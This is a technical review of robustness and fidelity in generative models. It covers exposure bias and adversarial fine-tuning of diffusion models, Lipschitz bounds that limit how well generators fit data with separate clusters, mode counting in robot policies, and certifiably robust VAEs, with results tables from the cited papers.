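Every x_t in training comes from a real image, but during sampling, every input after the first comes from the network's own earlier predictions and carries their errors. These inputs differ slightly from those the network saw in training, which makes its next prediction worse. Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, call this exposure bias, a term from language modelling, where a model trains on real text but generates from its own words. Shen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ADT*, also blame biased predictions and accumulating errors for the gap between generated and real images.

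Ning and colleagues measured how errors build up in ADM, a standard image diffusion network, using 32 by 32 pixel ImageNet images. They added noise to real images up to step t, ran the sampler back to a clean image, and compared the results with the real images. FID was 0.98 after 100 reverse steps, 2.59 after 500 and 3.54 after 1,000. Some of this rise occurs because a noisier starting point leaves the network more of the image to generate. But they also found that models trained with 1,000 steps usually gave their best FID when sampled with 100 to 300, which is hard to explain unless errors accumulate along the chain.

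### Random noise as a remedy

Their remedy, ADM-IP, adds a second random noise vector ξ to the training input, scaled by a small number γ, but leaves the target alone:

input: √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · (u + γξ); target: u

The extra noise simulates the errors of earlier sampling steps. In the experiment above, ADM-IP had an FID of 0.97 after 100 reverse steps and 2.74 after 1,000, so its advantage over ADM grew from 0.01 to 0.80. This growing gap is better evidence of accumulated error than the rise in ADM's FID. The extra noise did not reduce precision or recall.

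The network cannot separate u from ξ because both are Gaussian noise, so its best prediction of u is its estimate of the total noise, divided by 1 + γ². With γ = 0.1, it removes about 1% less noise than it detects. This small bias becomes important with other samplers.

### From distributional robustness to adversarial training

ADM-IP assumes that sampling errors look like Gaussian noise. Wang, Yi and colleagues drop this assumption in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) and train the model to withstand the worst error within a size limit.

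They first show that if each reverse step of the standard method adds a KL divergence of at most c, the divergence after k steps can reach the starting divergence plus kc. They also show that a step can be fully accurate only if it is very short or its input distribution is Gaussian. Image distributions are not Gaussian, so samplers that save time by taking a few long steps should be affected most.

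The ideal fix would train each step on the distribution the model produces at that point, with the true distribution at the next step as the target. Generating those inputs throughout training takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues instead use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen radius ρ of the true one, measured by KL divergence. If the model's distribution lies within that radius, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under the model's distribution.

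This can keep the error bound from growing with the number of sampling steps. Suppose the sampler starts within ρ of the true distribution, and the worst-case loss of every step is at most ρ. The first step then ends within ρ of its target, so the second step also starts within ρ, and so on to the final image.

Wang and colleagues then show that some shift δ of each training input turns this problem into ordinary noise prediction. They don't know which shift, so they train against the worst one within a budget, as in the min-max objective for flows:

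min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ‖u_θ(x_t + δ, t) − (u + δ/√(1 − a_t))‖² ]

The target now includes the shift δ. Removing the target noise from x_t + δ gives the same clean image x₀, so the network learns to undo the perturbation. Replacing the unknown shift with the worst possible one is a practical substitute and isn't exactly equivalent. The theory also doesn't specify the size of the perturbation, which Wang and colleagues chose by experiment.

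Their algorithm takes three or five gradient steps on δ for each batch and updates the network after every one. With the same number of network updates, it ran 2.6 times as fast as standard adversarial training and gave similar or better FIDs.

### FID by number of sampling steps

Wang and colleagues took pretrained ADM models for CIFAR-10 and 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet and fine-tuned copies with the ordinary loss, with ADM-IP's random noise, or adversarially, using the same number of updates each time. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss served as a control, because extra training alone might have improved the models.

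The table gives FIDs for two of the four samplers. IDDPM adds fresh noise at every step, while DPM-Solver is deterministic and designed to be accurate with few steps.

| Dataset and sampler | Steps | Plain fine-tuning | ADM-IP | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM | 5 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| | 20 | 10.58 | 7.81 | 6.60 |
| | 200 | 3.02 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver | 5 | 22.98 | 43.83 | 18.40 |
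| | 20 | 3.41 | 9.78 | 3.28 |
| | 200 | 2.97 | 10.11 | 3.00 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM | 5 | 78.87 | 67.12 | 45.65 |
| | 20 | 12.80 | 8.66 | 8.28 |
| | 200 | 3.48 | 3.08 | 3.16 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver | 5 | 27.82 | 32.43 | 17.36 |
| | 20 | 4.64 | 9.16 | 4.56 |
| | 200 | 4.13 | 9.77 | 4.10 |

Adversarial training beat plain fine-tuning in 51 of 56 comparisons across both datasets, all four samplers and seven step counts from 5 to 200. It did worse in the other five, mostly by small margins, and four of those were at 50 steps or more.

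Precision and recall mostly improved too. On ImageNet with 50 IDDPM steps, precision rose from 0.73 to 0.77 and recall from 0.57 to 0.59. With 20 DPM-Solver steps, precision rose from 0.69 to 0.72 but recall fell from 0.62 to 0.60, so some of the gain in quality may have come from a slight loss of variety. Classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 images generated by the adversarial model reached 91.6% accuracy on real images, compared with 91.0% for ADM and 89.2% for ADM-IP. A classifier trained on real images reached 92.5%.

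The method also helped a latent consistency model, which learns from an existing diffusion model to generate an image in a few steps. Its training target is an approximation, which creates a similar mismatch. In text-to-image generation, FID fell from 25.43 to 23.34 with one step and from 12.62 to 10.68 with eight, and the images matched their captions slightly better.

These figures show that a model trained against worst-case errors tolerates its own errors better. None of them measures resistance to an attacker, although the paper's title includes the word "robustness".

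### What a perturbed input should do to the output

In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) test robustness more directly by training diffusion models on heavily corrupted data and attacking them during sampling.

Adversarial training teaches a classifier invariance, meaning that a slightly altered picture of a cat should still get the label "cat". Invariance is the wrong goal for a network that predicts noise. If the network predicts the same noise for x_t and x_t + δ, subtracting that noise leaves δ in the picture, and the sampler drifts away from the data. When Briglia and colleagues imposed invariance on a CIFAR-10 model, its FID was 356.9.

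They ask for equivariance instead, meaning that a shift in the input should produce the matching shift in the predicted noise. Their loss is the ordinary one plus a weighted penalty, which in the notation used above is

‖u_θ(x_t + δ, t) − (u_θ(x_t, t) + δ/√(1 − a_t))‖²

The penalty resembles Wang and colleagues' loss, but it compares the network's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on the unperturbed input instead of with the true noise.

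ADM-IP also leaves its target unchanged when it perturbs the input, yet it works. Because its noise is random, the network can only respond by shrinking its prediction slightly. An invariance penalty forces the outputs for two specific inputs together, which contradicts the task of detecting noise.

Equivariance also has a drawback. When the predicted noise shifts exactly as equivariance requires, the implied clean image does not change. But an accurate denoiser's estimate of the clean image should change with the input wherever the input leaves some doubt about the original. For a single value with variance 1, mixed equally with noise (a_t = 0.5), the best estimate of the clean value is 0.71 times the input, while perfect equivariance would require a slope of zero. The penalty therefore pulls uncertain details towards an average.

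Adversarial training therefore narrows the learned distribution here, the opposite of its effect on flows. Briglia and colleagues report less variance in the generated data, smoother images and less fine detail, though they say no mode collapsed.

### Results on known distributions

Because the distribution of real images is unknown, Briglia and colleagues first built datasets with known distributions to check models against. Two were three-dimensional, one with points near a sloping plane and the other a mixture of three narrow Gaussians. They corrupted these with extra spread or with uniformly distributed outliers. On the plane, the ordinary model learned a faint extra mode from the noise, while the adversarially trained model kept a single mode. On the mixture, the adversarially trained model kept the three-part structure and had straighter sampling paths than the ordinary model.

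A high-dimensional test used models trained on synthetic images from a 25-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, derived from butterfly photographs. The distance of a generated image from this subspace gives its exact error. On clean data, the ordinary and robust models did about equally well. When 90% of the training images had Gaussian noise, the robust models did far better.

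The clean result is limited evidence of fidelity. These images contain no fine detail outside the subspace that a smoother model could lose, and a model that generated the same correct image every time would have zero error by this measure.

### Noisy data, clean data and attacks

On real photographs, adversarial training did much worse on clean data. The table gives FIDs with an ordinary 1,000-step sampler. "Noise" means that Gaussian noise was added to 90% of the training images, with the stated standard deviation on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. The models receive no information about which images are noisy, and the FID always compares their output with clean images.

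| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.20 | 28.68 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA (faces), clean | 3.49 | 19.83 |
| CelebA, noise 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 |
| CelebA, noise 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 |
| LSUN Bedroom, clean | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| LSUN Bedroom, noise 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| LSUN Bedroom, noise 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 |
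| Attack on 25% of sampling steps | 57.6 | 25.9 |
| Attack on 50% of sampling steps | 132.7 | 61.2 |
| Attack on all sampling steps | 248.6 | 132.6 |

On all three datasets, the adversarially trained model did better when trained on noisy images than on clean ones. It seems to remove fine variation whatever its source, so much of what it removes from noisy images is noise, while from clean images it removes real texture.

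Briglia and colleagues suggest that their CIFAR-10 model scores worse on FID because it removes background noise that belongs to the dataset. That may well be the reason, but a faithful model should reproduce a background that belongs to the data. The weight on the training penalty controls the smoothing, so a developer could choose a milder setting. Briglia and colleagues show sample images at several weights, which is not enough to draw a trade-off curve.

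Replacing the adversarial perturbation with a random one saves training time but works much less well. On noisy CIFAR-10, the random version did worse than ordinary training at noise 0.1 (scoring 79.21) but better at noise 0.2 (68.04). The adversarial version takes about 2.5 times as long to train as an ordinary model. It also produced fewer near-copies of its training images.

The attack in the table changes the partly denoised image during sampling. At each attacked sampling step, the attacker takes 20 gradient steps, averages each gradient over five random draws, and keeps the change within that sampling step's noise level. Few real attackers could alter the image during sampling, and Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a diagnostic. It targets each sampling step separately. An attacker who optimised the final image through the whole chain might do more damage, so the robust model's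 scores are a best case.

### When the trade-off reverses

Adversarial training should improve clean fidelity if its perturbations are similar in kind and size to errors the model would make anyway. Wang and colleagues' results largely fit this prediction. With DPM-Solver on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered FID by 38% at five steps, where the sampler's errors are large, and by under 2% at twenty. At fifty steps it raised FID slightly, from 4.15 to 4.34. With the stochastic IDDPM sampler, which needs many more steps to become accurate, adversarial training still improved FID at 200 steps.

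ADM-IP is a good test of whether the kind of error matters. Its random noise helped IDDPM at most step counts, but with 200 DPM-Solver steps on CIFAR-10 it raised FID from 2.97 to 10.11. A plausible cause is that ADM-IP tends to remove slightly too little noise. This bias can offset errors in IDDPM, but an accurate deterministic sampler has little error to offset, so the unremoved noise stays in the image.

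Perturbation size probably explains much of the gap between the two adversarial methods. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' best perturbation has a maximum length of 0.5, an average of about one brightness level per pixel value. Briglia and colleagues let the perturbation grow with the noise in x_t. When image and noise are equally mixed, its random starting point alone is typically about 17 long. A perturbation that large no longer resembles a small sampling error, and the network can become robust to it only by losing detail. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the methods also use different losses and one fine-tunes while the other mostly trains from scratch.

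Wang and colleagues varied the perturbation size in their method. For ten IDDPM steps on CIFAR-10, gradient step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 gave FIDs of 25.48, 15.88 and 27.57, compared with 21.94 for plain fine-tuning. The poor result at 0.5 fits the explanation, but the one at 0.05 does not, because shrinking the perturbation should make the method behave more like plain fine-tuning, not perform worse than it. Reusing each batch for several updates may be the cause.

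The errors can come from the training data instead of the sampler, as they did in the noisy-data experiments. A model that fits noisy data well reproduces the noise. Large adversarial perturbations resemble that noise, which is why adversarial training does better than standard training on noisy data but worse on clean images.

Shortening the sampling chain also reversed the result for Briglia and colleagues' models trained on clean CIFAR-10. At 1,000 steps, ordinary training scored 7.20 and training on perturbed inputs scored 28.68 (lower is better). Ordinary training did worse at 500 steps, with 28.07 against 24.34, and at 300, with 224.38 against 37.89. This fits too, but it is a weak reason to accept lower fidelity on clean data, because better samplers remove most of the short-chain error without retraining. Wang and colleagues' original ADM scored 3.14 on CIFAR-10 with only 50 DPM-Solver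 steps.

Neither group has shown a single model that withstands an attacker and also improves on ordinary training when the data are clean and the sampler runs at full length. Wang and colleagues' models have better clean fidelity but were not tested against attacks, while Briglia and colleagues' models resisted attacks with a large loss of clean fidelity. Running the sampling attack on a model trained with Wang and colleagues' small perturbations would show how much protection those perturbations give without that loss.

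## Limiting how sharply a generator can change: the cost for data with separate clusters

Instead of training a network on perturbed inputs, a developer can limit its sensitivity directly, through its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

If a generator g has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who changes its latent code by at most ε can change its output by at most Lε. A small L therefore limits the effect of every attack within that budget, including attacks nobody has tried. Similarly, if a loss has Lipschitz constant K, no perturbation within the budget can raise it by more than Kε. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith et al., 2018) extends this kind of bound to attackers who can move the whole data distribution by a limited average distance.

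Limiting how sharply a generator can change makes it less faithful to data that fall into separate clusters. The generator cannot jump from one cluster to the next, so it either produces samples in between or leaves some clusters out.

### How developers impose the limit

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Under the ℓ₂ norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and common activation functions have a constant of at most 1. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which keeps the network's constant at or below 1.

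The product can greatly overstate how steep a network is, because one layer may stretch directions that the next layer shrinks. Cranko and colleagues note that each added layer can loosen the bound further. Spectral normalisation can therefore make a network flatter than the developer intended. Orthogonal layers reduce this unintended flattening because all the singular values of their weight matrices equal 1. A square orthogonal layer therefore preserves every distance, and only the activation functions can shrink distances.

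A gradient penalty is a softer limit. The developer picks a target slope and adds a training-loss term that grows as the network's slope moves away from the target. Training measures the slope only at sampled inputs, so the network may be steeper elsewhere. This is why Lipschitz-VAEs, which offer a guarantee, need hard limits.

### Why a smooth generator leaves samples between clusters

In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) study generators that turn Gaussian noise into samples with a single deterministic network. GANs, VAEs and most normalising flows fit this description. Let Q be the distribution of the samples, A any set of outputs, and A_r the set of all points within a distance r of A. Their theorem states that

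Q(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q(A)) + r/L)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

If a generator draws dogs from some latent codes and foxes from others, its output has to cross the gap between the clusters on any path from a dog code to a fox code. If the gap is D wide and the output moves at most L for each unit of latent distance, the crossing takes a latent distance of at least D/L. The codes along the way produce images that are neither dogs nor foxes. These codes form a strip between the two regions, and a Gaussian latent distribution gives every such strip some probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the least probable strips have flat, parallel sides. Adding latent dimensions does not lower this minimum probability.

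For a mixture of two equal Gaussians with variance 1, whose centres are a distance D apart, an exact fit requires

L ≥ exp(D²/8)

In one dimension this follows from comparing densities. The Gaussian noise is densest at its centre, and the mixture's density at its midpoint is exp(−D²/8) times that peak. The generator has to map the centre of the noise to that midpoint, so it must stretch the space there by a factor of exp(D²/8), which is 7.4 at D = 4 and 90 at D = 6.

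An approximate fit requires a much smaller constant. At D = 20, the exact fit requires a constant of about 5 × 10²¹, but a generator with a constant of 400 can draw equally from both sides and put only 1% of its samples in the middle half of the gap.

If the clusters are disconnected, no generator with a finite Lipschitz constant L can fit the data exactly. For two equal clusters separated by D, Salmona and colleagues show that the total variation distance from the data is at least Φ(D/2L) − ½, though they acknowledge that their bounds are not tight. Setting r = D in the theorem gives a larger lower bound, Φ(D/L) − ½, which a generator can reach if each cluster is a single point. That generator sends half the noise to one cluster, and all the noise it maps into the gap comes from the half that would otherwise go to the other cluster. The table gives both bounds for D = 10, and the smallest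 share of samples that can fall in the gap if both clusters receive equal shares.

| Lipschitz constant L | Published floor on TV | Tighter floor on TV | Samples in the gap, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 38% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 8% |

A generator that reproduces one cluster perfectly and omits the other has a total variation distance of 0.50 from the data. At L = 5, this is lower than the distance when the generator covers both clusters equally, which is at least 0.68. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the same incentive for GANs, which may omit whole clusters to reduce the number of poor samples between clusters.

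The incentive to leave out a cluster is stronger when the cluster is rare. In the earlier example, foxes made up 2% of the photographs, and leaving them out increased the total variation distance by only 0.02. If D = L = 10, the theorem implies that a generator that produces foxes 2% of the time must put at least 12.6% of its samples in the gap.

More clusters also mean more boundaries between them. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) proves an upper bound on precision that falls to zero as the number of equally likely clusters grows, if the generator's constant and its recall stay fixed. In a two-dimensional test with 25 clusters, precision came close to zero when the clusters were 27 units apart.

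It is unclear how much this matters for photographs. Distances between images tend to grow with the number of pixels, which raises the constant a generator needs. But Salmona and colleagues note that nobody has established whether natural images form well-separated clusters. GANs and VAEs generate faces well, which suggests that images of faces may not form such clusters.

### GANs, VAEs and diffusion models on two clusters

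Salmona and colleagues trained VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on 50,000 numbers drawn equally from two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −m and m. At m = 10, the VAE produced both modes but also many values in between. The GAN did not produce these in-between values but missed parts of the distribution. The diffusion model reproduced both modes.

The measured slopes fit the theory. The GAN's generator was much steeper than the VAE's decoder, and both put about as few samples in the middle of the gap as their Lipschitz constants allowed. As m grew, both constants fell far below the value needed for an exact fit. The VAE is probably smoother because its training objective penalises a steep decoder. Making the decoder deeper raised its constant roughly in proportion to the depth, but making the GAN deeper made it unstable.

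They then limited the generator's Lipschitz constant. With spectral normalisation, which held the constant to at most 1, the GAN produced only one of the two modes. With gradient penalties targeting constants of 5, 15 and 25, it began to produce both modes as the target rose, but it also became more prone to mode collapse. Large GANs such as BigGAN still apply spectral normalisation to their generators because it stabilises training.

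The results on images were similar. One dataset contained 10,000 noisy copies each of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7. The GAN and the VAE failed to generate proper noisy copies of either digit. The diffusion model kept the digits apart but produced them in the wrong proportions. On ordinary handwritten 3s and 7s, which overlap more, all three models did better, but the diffusion model's proportions were still wrong. A model that avoids the gap between clusters can therefore still lack fidelity, especially if one cluster is rare.

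### A steep map made of mild steps

A diffusion model applies its network many times, and the stretch factors of the steps multiply. With 1,000 steps, each has to stretch distances by only about 0.45% to reach the factor of 90 needed at D = 6. Salmona and colleagues found that their diffusion network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant even though the sampler separated the modes well. They suggest that the sampler as a whole is much steeper than the network.

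*Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) gives the continuous version of this calculation. If L_t limits the rate at which nearby sampling paths can separate at time t, a difference in the starting noise can grow by a factor of at most exp(∫L_t dt). A limit on each step therefore limits the whole chain, but the combined limit may be too loose to be useful. If each step can stretch distances by up to 1%, a thousand steps can stretch them by a factor of up to about 21,000. Robustness to Briglia and colleagues' step-by-step attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who plans through the whole chain.

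The isoperimetric inequality also gives a lower bound on what such an attacker can do. Suppose a sampler produces two equal clusters perfectly, with nothing in between. Then at least 2Φ(ε) − 1 of its noise inputs lie within ε of an input that produces the other cluster. For any such sampler, that is at least 8% of inputs for ε = 0.1 and 68% for ε = 1. A change of length 1 is small for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, where the starting noise vector typically has length about 55. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, ε measures the combined change to all the noise vectors, and an attacker who controls only the first may achieve less. The altered output would still be a faithful sample, but from the wrong cluster.

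Stéphanovitch proves that an ideal sampler has a finite Lipschitz constant for a broad class of distributions, but the proof requires the region containing the data to be convex, which excludes disconnected clusters. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) considers flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a learned velocity carries noise to data. It reports that no general Lipschitz bound on the velocity exists without assumptions about the data. The individual steps may therefore also have to become steep.

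A trained network may be smoother than it should be. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 million samples, they found some in the gaps between the Gaussians, where the data have practically no probability. A diffusion network learns the score, the gradient of the log-density, by predicting noise. The true score changes abruptly between modes, but the network learned a smoother version, which produced the samples in the gaps.

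These modes are 20 standard deviations apart, as they are in Salmona and colleagues' test at m = 10. The results probably differ partly because the sample here is very large, which can reveal failures too rare to see in an ordinary histogram. The errors became less common with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap, and in a grid of 25 modes they appeared only between nearest neighbours. Aithal and colleagues saw similar errors in images. A model trained on pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon sometimes generated pictures with two of the same shape, and a model trained on photographs of hands generated hands with extra fingers.

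Some smoothing is useful, however. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that smoothing the score can make a model generate points between training examples that lie along a line or a simple curve, instead of only reproducing the examples. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening the score only in the uncertain regions between modes.

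### How many routes a smooth robot policy can keep

The same limit affects robots that learn from demonstrations. A robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, while the average of the two routes leads straight into it. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) bound the number of such modes that a policy can represent. They treat the complete sampler, including all the steps of a diffusion or flow model, as one map with Lipschitz constant L. A mode counts as represented if it receives more than a share τ of the probability. If the modes are at least D apart, the number N of represented modes satisfies

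N ≤ 1 + ⌊ 2(√(2π)·|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π)·τ) · L/D ⌋

This is very loose. With τ = 1% and L = D, it allows 546 modes, although fewer than 100 modes can each have more than 1% of the probability. An intermediate step in their proof gives a much better limit:

N ≤ 1 / Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + D/2L)

It allows 29 modes when L = D, 10 when L = D/2, and 2 when L = D/4.

They also derive a trade-off between steepness and the share B of the probability that falls outside every mode:

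L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (D/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density. Datres and colleagues tested this with a flow policy on four simulated navigation tasks. In the table, the required steepness is the minimum needed to represent every route at τ = 1% while keeping B at 1%. The bridge fraction is the share of the noise space that gives invalid routes, which they estimated by interpolation.

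| Task | Valid routes | Required L/D | Measured L/D | Bridge fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 4.0 | 17.7 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The policy represented all the routes in three tasks and 15 of 16 in Corridor, yet it failed more than half the time on the two hardest tasks. Counting modes alone would not have revealed these failures. The results do not prove that smoothness caused them, because there are only four tasks and they also differ in difficulty, but the pattern matches what the trade-off predicts.

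Most standard robot benchmarks would not reveal the problem. Datres and colleagues estimated an average of 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation in five simulated benchmarks, and a policy that always predicts a single action remained competitive. On a real tissue-grasping task with two valid choices, the single-action policy averaged them and never succeeded. Another policy collapsed to one choice and still succeeded 85% of the time. When any valid action will do, losing a mode may therefore barely reduce utility, even though it reduces fidelity.

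### Limits on the discriminator work differently

Many GANs limit the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, which changes how training measures the gap between generated and real data. This does not restrict how steep the generator can be, so the bounds above do not apply, and the generator gains no guarantee against changes to its latent code.

Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, analyse a discriminator φ trained to maximise

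E_Q[φ] − E_P[exp(φ − 1)]

for two distributions Q and P. With no limit on φ, the maximum equals KL(Q‖P), which is infinite if Q produces anything that P cannot. With a limit L, it stays finite. When L is small, it behaves like L times the Wasserstein distance, and as L grows it approaches the KL divergence.

Suppose Q and P each consist of a single point, a distance D apart. The KL divergence is infinite however close the points are, so it gives the generator no direction to improve. With the limited discriminator, the divergence is exactly L·D, which falls steadily as the generated point approaches the real one. Pinto and Birmpa prove that when the two distributions share no points, the best discriminator's values on Q's points rise to infinity as L grows, while those on P's points stay bounded above.

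A moderate limit can therefore help fidelity, particularly early in training, when generated and real samples hardly overlap. Tanielian and colleagues say that such discriminators greatly reduce mode collapse. Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting with a small L and raising it as the distributions get closer, though their theorems do not prove that this would produce a better model.

### Discarding samples and adding randomness

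The lower bounds assume that the developer keeps every output. Tanielian and colleagues instead discard outputs from where the generator is steepest, because those are likely to lie between clusters. They estimate the slope at a latent code by making small random changes to the code and measuring how far the output moves. The method requires no retraining. On a mixture of nine Gaussians, keeping the 70% of samples with the lowest estimated slopes gave almost perfect precision.

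Their results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) were less clear. The FIDs use features from a classifier trained on each dataset, so they are not comparable with ordinary FIDs.

| Method | MNIST precision / recall | MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST precision / recall | Fashion-MNIST FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 91.2 / 93.7 | 24.3 | 86.3 / 88.2 | 259.7 |
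| Keep flattest 90% | 92.5 / 92.9 | 26.9 | 88.6 / 86.6 | 257.4 |
| Keep flattest 80% | 93.3 / 91.8 | 33.1 | 89.8 / 84.9 | 396.2 |
| Several generators | 93.4 / 92.3 | 16.8 | 87.4 / 88.1 | 253.0 |

Discarding samples raised precision but lowered recall, and at 80% it made FID much worse. Tanielian and colleagues argue that FID suits disconnected data poorly because it fits a single Gaussian to each set. Their objection is fair, but the lower recall also suggests a loss of real variety, so steepness is an imperfect sign of a bad sample.

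If a developer could detect every bad sample, discarding them could give both fidelity and robustness. In the example with D = L = 10 and equal clusters, the developer would discard 38% of the samples and keep both clusters in the right proportions. The remaining codes for one cluster would be at least 1 unit from those for the other, so an attacker with a budget below 1 unit could not switch clusters. Discarding samples would take extra computation. For diffusion models, Aithal and colleagues detect bad samples by how much the predicted image varies during the last sampling steps. On artificial datasets, this removed over 95% of the samples outside the data's range and kept 96% of the others.

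Adding randomness may also offer a way around the bound, and Salmona and colleagues point to earlier work that added it to normalising flows. But more Gaussian noise is not enough by itself. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, so it still applies if the output depends smoothly on all the noise inputs together.

A developer can avoid the bound by training one smooth generator per cluster and picking between them at random, so that no generator has to cross a gap. An attacker who can alter the latent code but not the choice of generator cannot move a sample to another cluster. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced the GAN of this type in the last row of the table. It had the best FID on both datasets and lost less recall than keeping the flattest 80% did. Its developers still had to choose the number of generators without knowing how many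 clusters the data contained. Class labels can play the same role when available, but a single class may contain several clusters. Tanielian and colleagues found this with BigGAN's pictures of bubbles, where the steepest codes still gave many of the bad samples.

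## Autoencoders with guaranteed robustness, and what the guarantee costs

A developer who limits how sharply a generator's output changes with its input can prove how far an attacker can move that output. A VAE also has an encoder, so a proof has to cover both networks. Since 2020, researchers have trained small VAEs for which they can calculate in advance the worst behaviour that a perturbation of a given maximum size can cause. These VAEs reconstruct images less accurately, and some also generate blurrier samples. Newer training methods have reduced this loss of quality. Other defences reduce quality even less, but they come without a guarantee.

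### Two ways to attack an autoencoder

One attack steers the encoding towards a target. The attacker picks a target image x_t and looks for the small change δ that makes the encoding of the altered input resemble the target's:

minimise KL(q(z|x + δ)‖q(z|x_t)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The decoder then receives nearly the same code as it would for the target. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman this way, and an ordinary VAE's reconstruction looked substantially like the magazine editor Anna Wintour.

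The maximum damage attack has no target and moves the reconstruction as far as possible from the original one. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues ran it on three image datasets in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2021). Most of the damage came from changes to the mean of the encoding, and little from changes to its standard deviation.

Willetts and colleagues trace both attacks to encoders that add too little noise. If the encoding is almost noiseless, training only requires each code to decode to its own image, so neighbouring codes can decode to unrelated images, as in a lookup table. A defence can make the encoder and decoder smoother, or it can make the encodings noisier so that nearby codes have to decode to similar images.

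### proVAE: carrying intervals through the network

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, defend against an attacker who wants to lower an image's likelihood, as in the attacks on flows. Their model, proVAE, replaces each pixel value with an interval from ε below it to ε above it, and calculates how wide the interval can become at each layer.

Suppose a layer multiplies one input by 2, another by −1, and adds the results. If the inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3], the output is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Common activation functions never decrease as their input rises, so applying them to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval.

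The encoder's output is then an interval for the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each latent variable. Adding the encoder's random noise gives an interval for the latent code, and the decoder turns this into an interval for every output pixel. The two terms of the ELBO can now take their worst values. The KL term for one latent variable is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), which is always largest at an end of the intervals. The reconstruction term uses the largest possible squared gap between each pixel and its reconstruction. Together they give a lower bound:

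ELBO_low(x) ≤ ELBO(x + δ) ≤ log Q(x + δ) whenever ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Condessa and Kolter train the VAE to raise ELBO_low instead of the ordinary ELBO. The table gives results on test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The ELBO values depend on their fixed decoder variance, so they are not comparable with those in other papers.

| Training budget | MNIST, clean ELBO | MNIST, guaranteed ELBO | CIFAR-10, clean ELBO | CIFAR-10, guaranteed ELBO |
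|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | −28.4 | – | −76.1 | – |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.02 | −34.0 | −39.2 | −97.4 | −132.1 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 | −44.4 | −105.2 | −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

The first small amount of robustness lowers the clean ELBO the most for its size. On both datasets, the drop at a budget of 0.01 is 27% of the drop at a budget of 0.1.

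Condessa and Kolter also attacked ten MNIST digits with a budget of 0.1. The ordinary VAE's ELBO fell from −28 to −114, while the ELBO of the model trained at 0.1 fell from −41 to −50. The model trained at 0.01 did surprisingly well, falling from −31 to −59. Compared with the ordinary VAE, it gained 86% as much ELBO under attack as the model trained at 0.1, and lost only 22% as much on clean images. However, its guarantee covers only changes up to 0.01, so a better attack at 0.1 might do far more damage.

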